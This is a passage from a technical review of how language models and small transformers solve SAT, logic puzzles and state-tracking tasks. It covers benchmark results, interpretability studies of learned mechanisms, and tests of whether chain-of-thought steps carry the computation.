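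Nemotron had the most trouble with the random unsatisfiable formulas. It gave an answer for 28 of them, used up all its tokens every time and was right only once. The solver Glucose typically needs only about a dozen conflicts for such formulas of this size, so exponential growth in the necessary search cannot explain the failure. The model used a much less efficient method, made mistakes, or both.

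### Pairs that differ in one place

A bias toward answering "satisfiable" can make accuracy misleading. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5, on random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables. With at least five clauses per variable, nearly all such formulas are unsatisfiable. Most of the models still called them satisfiable, so their accuracy fell to almost zero. GPT-5 gave this answer less often as the number of clauses increased, but its answers shifted later and more gradually than actual satisfiability did.

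Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas by taking an unsatisfiable formula with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable and changing it in one place to make it satisfiable. The change could reverse a negation, replace a variable or remove a clause. For example, reversing one negation turns the unsatisfiable formula x AND (NOT x) into x AND x, which is satisfiable. A model gets credit only if it classifies both formulas in a pair correctly, so always giving the same answer scores zero and random guessing scores 25 percent on average.

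Each size had 70 pairs. GPT-5 got both formulas right in 79 percent of pairs with 25 variables, but in only 35 percent with 50 variables. Only about 20 percent of its runs at 50 variables finished without timing out. The 35 percent must therefore refer to the finished runs, so it is based on few pairs, and it is not far above guessing. Models without extended reasoning generally scored below 20 percent once formulas had 25 variables or more. This is worse than guessing because many of them almost always answered "satisfiable".

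Surface statistics probably don't explain GPT-5's result at 25 variables, because the two formulas in each pair have nearly the same number of clauses. GPT-5 also could not have written out all 33 million possible assignments. Its success is therefore consistent with a search that rules out many assignments at once, and the timeouts at 50 variables are consistent with such a search taking longer as variables are added. But Zhang and colleagues did not observe the search itself, and timeouts can have other causes.

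#### Easier formulas and other forms of the same problem

The same test with 2-SAT formulas shows that structure matters as well as size. GPT-5 remained accurate on pairs with up to 50 variables, the size at which most of its 3-SAT runs timed out. This supports the explanation that models can solve large instances from easy families. But Claude Opus 4 got almost no 2-SAT pairs right beyond ten variables, again because it rarely recognized an unsatisfiable formula.

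Zhang and colleagues also converted the 3-SAT formulas into instances of vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some set of at most k points in a graph touches every edge. At 25 variables, GPT-5's score fell from 79 percent of pairs to about 27 percent. Across all models, 75.3 percent of the answers stayed the same after the conversion. When the two answers differed, the one for the original formula was right 73 percent of the time.

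The standard reduction makes the instance much larger, turning a formula with 25 variables and 95 clauses into a graph with 335 vertices and 595 edges. GPT-5's lower score may therefore come from the size of the graph, the unfamiliar form or both. When the researchers instead converted the formulas into a three-dimensional packing problem, 80.2 percent of the answers stayed the same, and neither form had a clear advantage on the rest.

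They also tested GPT-5 on standard graph-coloring problems of size 30, edited in the same way to form pairs. It answered about 77 percent of individual instances correctly, but only 60 percent of pairs. Accuracy on individual instances can therefore overstate how reliably a model detects the detail that determines the answer, even outside random SAT.

### Small random formulas near the threshold

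Models can fail even when the number of possible assignments is small. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested models on random 3-SAT formulas with 1 to 11 clauses per variable and at most 10 variables, so no formula had more than 1,024 possible assignments. A formula with 10 variables and 43 clauses, close to the satisfiability threshold of about 4.26 clauses per variable, has 3.3 solutions on average.

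In the main test, each formula was presented as a problem about ordering from a menu. Each person likes some dishes and dislikes others, and is satisfied if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model had to find an order that satisfied everyone or report that none existed.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on the easy formulas, which have few or many clauses, but their accuracy fell to about 10 percent near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the main comparison, also did worse near the threshold, but its accuracy there was still higher than that of the other models on the easy formulas.

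Most of these models could not reliably solve formulas with ten variables, so small size alone cannot explain success. On satisfiable formulas, the models other than R1 were more accurate when more assignments satisfied the formula, as expected if they were partly guessing. R1's accuracy did not depend on the number of solutions, which suggests that it was searching. R1 was almost always right on 2-SAT and Horn formulas, so it also benefited from easy families.

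#### What the chain of thought contained

Hazra and colleagues included R1 partly because they could read its whole chain of thought. R1 set a variable, worked out which other values followed, and backtracked when it reached a contradiction. It sometimes went straight back to the choice that had caused the conflict, as modern solvers do. GPT-4o assigned values one after another without backtracking.

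R1 still made errors that a solver would not. In one case it considered only 47 of 48 clauses, and in another it treated a variable as fixed after backtracking had cleared its value. It also stopped some searches before covering every case. R1 usually recognized satisfiable formulas when it only had to decide whether they were satisfiable, but near the threshold it often failed to find a satisfying assignment. Even though R1 did search, its correct "yes" answers may have depended partly on cues or guessing.

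R1 wrote more tokens as the number of clauses per variable increased. Its output stayed long beyond the threshold, where a solver's running time falls, because it often tried several approaches before concluding that a formula had no solution. Nemotron's long outputs on random unsatisfiable formulas fit the same pattern.

Hazra and colleagues describe R1's output as growing polynomially with input length, and relate this to the theorem that polynomially many steps increase a transformer's power. However, the formulas have at most ten variables, too few to distinguish polynomial growth from slow exponential growth, so the trend does not suggest that R1 has a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT.

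#### Giving the model a solver

In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo only translated each menu into clauses and passed them to MiniSat, a standard solver. Accuracy reached almost 100 percent at every ratio of clauses to variables, much higher than when the model worked alone. This is direct evidence that an external tool can raise accuracy on hard instances without improving the model's own search. The translation was unusually easy, however, because every menu followed the same template, and an ordinary program could have done it.

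### Long answers and hard problems

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 Apple study by Shojaee and colleagues, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write fewer reasoning tokens, even though they had not reached their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the failure. The main dispute over the study was how to interpret the Tower of Hanoi failures. The puzzle is not NP-hard, but its solution has 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, so failure on large versions may reflect the length of the answer rather than difficulty in finding it.

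In a reply the same month, Alex Lawsen argued that the largest puzzles did not fit within the output limit. At ten tokens per move, for example, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, which take 4,095 moves, but not for 13, which take 8,191. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote one in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules.

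Output limits and impossible puzzles explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not all the others. The solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes only about 10,000 tokens, yet the models failed there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution, although it almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Claude may have done better on the Tower of Hanoi partly because it had seen more examples during training and could recall them.

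Lawsen's programming test shows that the models knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of moves without a mistake. The Apple study and the reply thus tested different abilities, much as asking a model for the answer to an NP-complete problem tests a different ability from asking it for a program that finds the answer.

#### Sudden drops in accuracy

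*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended this approach to nine puzzles, including four that are NP-complete in their general form (satisfiability, graph coloring, Sudoku and cryptarithmetic). The six models tested included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped suddenly, often by more than half, beyond a point that depended on the task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and a model that did better on one kind of puzzle did not necessarily do better on others.

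A small, constant error rate can cause a sudden drop in accuracy even if the model uses the right algorithm throughout. In Utsho and colleagues' own analysis of the Tower of Hanoi, a model that makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, completes a puzzle of m moves with probability p^m. With p = 99.9 percent, it solves five disks 97 percent of the time, ten disks 36 percent and twelve disks less than 2 percent. Utsho and colleagues interpret the sudden drops as evidence of brittle heuristics, because they expect a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, but a constant error rate is a simpler explanation.

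One suggested measure of complexity for satisfiability problems is the ratio of clauses to variables. But random formulas are hardest for solvers near the threshold ratio at which they go from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. If a model's accuracy drops as the ratio rises, the cause may be difficult search near the threshold or, above it, a bias toward answering "satisfiable".

#### Hard problems with short answers

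In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue against tests whose answers grow exponentially, because failures caused by faulty reasoning are hard to distinguish from those caused by token limits. In their view, the Tower of Hanoi mainly tests whether a model can keep track of a repetitive procedure. They also leave satisfiability out of their benchmark, ProofGrid, because a model could pass the formula to a solver.

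ProofGrid requires models to write, check and complete formal proofs only a few pages long. Many of the tasks use propositional logic, where deciding whether a conclusion follows is in general as hard as deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable. On one of the simpler proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 35 percent of the time, DeepSeek 3.1 49 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94 percent. All the models still had serious difficulty with the hardest tasks in 2026.

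Since these proofs fit easily within the models' output limits, the failures must have other causes. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often included an invalid step in a proof but correctly rejected the same step when shown it alone. In those cases, the model could judge the step but did not do so while writing the proof.

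## What has been found inside transformers that solve these problems

Accuracy rarely shows how a model reached its answers. A model could answer a question about a ten-variable formula correctly by trying every assignment at once, writing out a search, favoring one answer, or relying on memory. To tell these apart, researchers examine the model's weights and its activations, the vectors it computes between input and output. They can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some quantity, such as the parity of the input so far, from the activations at one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on an altered input, restore some activations from the original input, and check whether the original answer returns.

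### Shortcuts to automata

A finite automaton that reads 100 symbols updates its state 100 times in sequence. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues tested whether transformers with far fewer than 100 layers could learn to output the same states without writing intermediate steps. They trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including the five-cup problem. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences of 100 symbols. But training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they continued.

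These models have at most 16 layers, so they cannot have made one update per layer. They must have used what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input. Combining updates in pairs gives a shortcut of logarithmic depth for every automaton. Many automata also have a constant-depth shortcut, which extends the counting method for three and four cups. Krohn and Rhodes proved that any automaton that does not contain a group like that of the five cups breaks down into counters and simple memory cells, each of which one transformer layer can simulate.

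In one task, a walker moves along a line of cells with a wall at each end, and a move into a wall has no effect. On four cells numbered 0 to 3, the moves right, right, right, right, left take the walker from cell 0 to cell 2. Adding up all the moves gives 3, because the sum includes the blocked move. A better method is to find the last time the walker stood at a wall and add only the moves since then. Here the walker was at cell 3 after the fourth move, and one move left leads to cell 2.

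Liu and colleagues prove that two layers can carry out this method for any number of cells. In a trained model, they found attention heads that fit the construction. One head in the first layer spread its attention evenly, as a sum requires, and two heads in the fourth layer picked out visits to the left and right walls. They could interpret only a few simple models this way, and they do not claim that trained networks generally match their constructions.

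The models' errors gave researchers indirect evidence of how transformers compute PARITY. The models had trained on strings in which half the bits were 1 on average, and they became less accurate when that share changed, especially on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. We would expect this if a model counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd. Fewer than one in 10,000 random 100-bit strings have more than 70 ones, so a model has almost no chance to learn during training whether such high counts are odd. Models that wrote out the state after each symbol, with attention biased toward recent tokens, stayed accurate.

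### Two ways to compose permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that compose permutations of three or five objects in a single pass. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on sequences of 100 permutations, with the arrangement after each permutation as the label. They then compared the trained models with four possible mechanisms.

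| Mechanism | How it combines the moves | Position that holds the first move's effect after l layers | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more move in each layer | l | No |
| Parallel | By counting, in a fixed number of layers (three objects only) | The last one, once those layers are complete | No |
| Associative | In pairs, then pairs of pairs | 2^l − 1 | Yes |
| Parity-associative | Parity by counting, the rest in pairs | The last one for parity, 2^l − 1 for the rest | Yes |

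Positions in the table start at 0. In a sequence of eight moves, the associative mechanism carries the first move's effect from position 0 to position 1 in the first layer, to position 3 in the second and to position 7 in the third. Patching can reveal this path. If researchers change the first move and then restore the original activations at positions 0 to 3 after the second layer, the original answer should return. Restoring only positions 0 to 2 should have no effect with the associative mechanism but would be enough with the sequential one.

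In the trained models, the number of positions that had to be restored grew exponentially from layer to layer. The share of arrangements that probes could read correctly also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Some models followed this pattern throughout. Others first computed the parity of the arrangement, using early-layer heads that attended to moves made up of an odd number of swaps. When Li and colleagues patched the middle layers of these models, the models tended to give arrangements with the wrong parity.

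Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different mechanisms. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism, and Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn the one that uses parity. Training first on parity alone pushed models toward the parity mechanism. The associative models generally remained accurate on longer sequences, whereas the parity models got the full arrangement wrong at lengths where they still predicted parity correctly.

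Both mechanisms need more layers as the sequence grows, which agrees with the theory for five objects. For three objects, counting could solve the problem in a fixed number of layers, but the trained models did not learn to do this. They also did not make full use of the scan. Seven rounds are enough for 100 moves, and Pythia-160M's 12 layers could in principle cover 4,096 moves at one round per layer, but accuracy fell steeply not far beyond the training length.

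Li and colleagues note that their tests give necessary but not sufficient evidence of a mechanism. They also leave open whether language models use these mechanisms to follow events in ordinary text. The format of the problem can affect whether a transformer learns it. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, the permutations appear as code that occasionally prints variables, and the model learns by predicting the next token. Transformers failed at this version, while suitable linear recurrent networks learned it.

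### A 2-SAT solver that tries every assignment

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues interpreted a two-layer transformer that decides whether 2-SAT formulas are satisfiable. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables. The model answered in one pass, with 99.76 percent accuracy on new formulas.

In the first layer, attention at the second variable of each clause focuses on that variable and the one before it, so this position collects the whole clause. In the second layer, attention gathers information from these ten positions and passes it to the feedforward block at the final position.

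Only 34 of that block's 512 neurons noticeably affect the answer. All 34 push it toward "satisfiable", and each responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the answer "satisfiable", so the last step works like an OR. The model has thus learned to test the 32 possible assignments in parallel.

In principle, a single neuron can test one assignment. The clause (x OR NOT y), for example, is false only if x = 0 and y = 1. Attention can count the clauses that an assignment makes false. If a neuron starts at 1 and loses 1 for each false clause, it stays above zero only if the assignment satisfies every clause. However, some of the trained neurons respond to several assignments, and for some, an additional satisfying assignment lowers the activation.

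Palumbo and colleagues checked their interpretation by comparing each part with the model and by substituting it into the model. Their account of the first layer identified the clauses correctly in every test formula. They tried two accounts of the 34 neurons, one using decision trees and the other using simple lists of assignments. The decision trees predicted which neurons would be active for about 82 percent of formulas, and the lists did so for about 69 percent. But replacing the model's own computation with the decision trees changed 1.3 percent of its answers, while replacing it with the lists changed only 0.3 percent. An interpretation can therefore reproduce a model's answers well while describing its internal steps less accurately.

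Testing every assignment works only for a bounded number of variables, because the number of assignments doubles with each variable while the number of neurons is fixed. Ten variables already give twice as many assignments as the block has neurons. The learned method also doesn't use the if-then rules that make 2-SAT easy at any size. It would work just as well for 3-SAT with five variables, so at this size it hardly matters that 2-SAT is in P and 3-SAT is NP-complete.

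### Backtracking in written steps

A model that writes its steps can test assignments one after another instead. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, constructed a transformer that does this with DPLL, the classical backtracking search on which conflict-driven solvers build. DPLL guesses a value, works out which other values follow, and reverses its last guess if it reaches a contradiction. Consider the formula

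(NOT x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR NOT x2 OR x3) AND (NOT x2 OR NOT x3) AND (x1 OR x3).

By the rules of the construction, a search that begins with x1 = 1 proceeds as follows.

| Step | Current values | What the clauses show | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing follows yet | Guess x1 = 1 |
| 2 | x1 = 1 | The first clause needs x2 | x2 = 1 |
| 3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | The second clause needs x3 | x3 = 1 |
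| 4 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | The third clause is false | Backtrack |
| 5 | None | The guess x1 = 1 has failed | x1 = 0 |
| 6 | x1 = 0 | The fourth clause needs x3 | x3 = 1 |
| 7 | x1 = 0, x3 = 1 | The third clause needs NOT x2 | x2 = 0 |
| 8 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | Every clause is true | Satisfiable |

At step 3, the third clause would equally force x3 = 0, and the search would reach a contradiction either way.

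The model checks all clauses in the same forward pass. It represents each clause as a list of zeros and ones, one for each of x1, x2, x3, NOT x1, NOT x2 and NOT x3. The first clause is 010100. After the guess x1 = 1, only NOT x1 is false, so the list of entries that could still be true is 111011. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1, so one way to satisfy the clause remains. A result of 0 would mean a contradiction. An attention head can pick out the clauses with the lowest result, so the number of written steps does not depend on the number of clauses.

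For p variables, the construction needs seven layers, five attention heads per layer and at most p · 2^(p+1) tokens. The vectors get longer as p grows, so each maximum number of variables requires its own model. Because the construction uses exponentially many tokens and a growing model, the result does not conflict with the limits on solving NP-complete problems.

Pan and colleagues also turned the construction into a working model for up to 20 variables and 88 clauses. It correctly classified every formula in their tests, including random ones near the satisfiability threshold. At 20 variables it wrote at most about 485 tokens, compared with a theoretical maximum of 42 million, because deductions eliminated most of the search. The attention scores had to be large enough for softmax to concentrate on the right clauses. With smaller scores, the model made mistakes, and more of them as the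 number of variables grew.

#### What trained versions learned

Pan and colleagues also trained models with ordinary language-model architectures, at 70 and 160 million parameters, to imitate such traces. One set of models was trained on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and another on formulas with 11 to 15. Within these ranges, the models classified at least 99.1 percent of new formulas correctly, even when the formulas came from a different random distribution than the training data. Some test sets consisted of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas that differed in a single place, so counting clauses could not explain the results.

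The written steps were less reliable than the verdicts. One model gave the correct verdict for 99.8 percent of formulas but wrote a fully valid trace for only 86.1 percent of the same formulas. An invalid step may be harmless, for example if it leads to a branch that fails anyway. The verdict also may not depend entirely on the trace. Pan and colleagues checked the models' written text, not their activations, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

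Accuracy fell sharply when formulas had more variables than the training formulas. Pan and colleagues see this as support for their theory, in which the size of the model depends on the number of variables. But their hand-built model handles every size from 4 to 20 variables with one set of weights, so the theory does not explain why a model trained on up to 10 variables would fail at 12. The limit more likely comes from the weights that training produced.

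### Whether the written steps carry the computation

A chain of thought may look like a search even if the model gets its answer in some other way. Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written steps by changing one of them. Suppose a model adds 3, 5 and 6 modulo 7 and writes the running totals 3, 1 and 0. If researchers change the 1 to a 2 before the model continues, a model that relies on the written total will finish with 1, because 2 + 6 is 1 modulo 7. A model that still finishes with 0 did not rely on the altered total, but it may have detected the error and recomputed the sum from the input.

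#### Replacing the steps with dots

Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, tested transformers with about a million parameters on strings of nested brackets. One task was to find the path to the most deeply nested pair. In the string ([]){}, the answer is the opening brackets ( and [. The written steps remove irrelevant pairs one at a time until only the path is left. The other task was to find the largest group of neighboring brackets with nothing inside them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nesting depths or group sizes that did not occur in training.

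| Task | Values left out of training | No steps | Written steps | Dots instead of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest path | Middle | 80.5 | 98.0 | 4.3 |
| Deepest path | Highest | 50.9 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| Largest group | Middle | 85.8 | 97.1 | 29.1 |
| Largest group | Highest | 23.9 | 62.2 | 0.0 |

The improvement therefore depends on the content of the steps, not just on the extra positions. Models did much worse with dots than with no steps, so the dots may have interfered with the method the models used when they wrote no steps. Filler helped some of the large models that Brauer and colleagues tested, so results from tiny models can differ widely from those at larger scale. Written steps also lowered accuracy on the path task, from 39.6 percent to 21.6 percent, when training left out the shallowest nesting and the test examples needed longer traces than any in training.

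#### Interventions on language models

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) applies the altered-step test to language models by changing one step, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. How much the answer depended on the altered step varied with task difficulty. The researchers could detect this variation in the model's activations but could not reliably control it by adding vectors to those activations.

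*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests the written text by giving one version of a model another version's reasoning on arithmetic problems that involve carrying digits. The supplied reasoning clearly changed the answers, and reasoning from the version with more training helped more. Both versions responded to the supplied reasoning in much the same way, so the difference seemed to come from the text rather than from how each version used it. Two attempts to change the carries directly in the activations had no clear effect, but as the paper notes, this does not show that the activations contain no information about carries.

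The written steps in a chain of thought can matter even if the model uses the same internal features, or recurring activation patterns, with and without them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it writes a chain of thought. Features active in both cases accounted for essentially all of the measured effect on the output, and those active only during a chain of thought added nothing. The written steps could still carry the computation, because the model can apply the same features to different text at each step. A model that simulates a Turing machine, for example, applies the same table of rules at every step while the text changes.

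The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that reasoning happens mainly in the activations. It gives most weight to interventions that keep the amount of computation equal, and treats probes alone as only suggestive. By that standard, replacing the written steps with dots is a useful control because it keeps the extra positions but not the passing of results from one token to the next. The paper accepts that visible steps can be part of the reasoning when a task requires explicit intermediate results.

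Circuit theory helps identify the tasks that require a chain of thought, because a transformer has to write out intermediate steps only when a computation is too long for one forward pass. If the input is small enough for one pass, the model may not need a chain of thought, so tests on short problems can make it look less important than it is on long ones.

Models can still make errors over long chains of thought. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps. Using written reasoning alone, three models got all five documents right, while five got at most one right. Language models usually read a single event correctly, so the main difficulty is combining the events.

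### Telling the methods apart

For satisfiability, different methods should leave different signs in the activations, in the written steps or in the pattern of errors.

| Method | Signs that would point to it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel enumeration | Neurons or positions that respond to particular assignments; no need for written steps | The two-layer 2-SAT model of Palumbo and colleagues |
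| Learned heuristics | Changing a surface feature, in the text or the activations, changes the verdict even when the correct verdict stays the same | Error patterns in large models, such as a bias toward "satisfiable" |
| Recall | Renaming the variables lowers accuracy | One model's answers to pigeonhole formulas in Verma's tests |
| Written search | Changing a value in the chain changes the deductions that follow | Valid traces from Pan and colleagues' trained models; readable backtracking by DeepSeek R1 |

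In these studies, the evidence from inside a model comes from a small transformer trained on a single task. For large models, the evidence in the table is answers and written text, which more than one method can often explain. For example, enumeration and written search both fail once formulas have too many variables, but only search should benefit from a larger token budget. Similarly, sensitivity to variable names can result from either a stored solution or a heuristic that responds to unusual notation.

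Editing a written step and patching activations would together show more clearly whether a model searches through its written steps or already has a solution in its activations. In the three-variable example, researchers could change x1 = 0 at step 5 back to x1 = 1. If the model searches through its written steps, it should then deduce x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 and reach the same contradiction. If it already has a solution, it could call the formula satisfiable without returning to the failed branch. In that case, patching the activations that hold the solution should change its answer.
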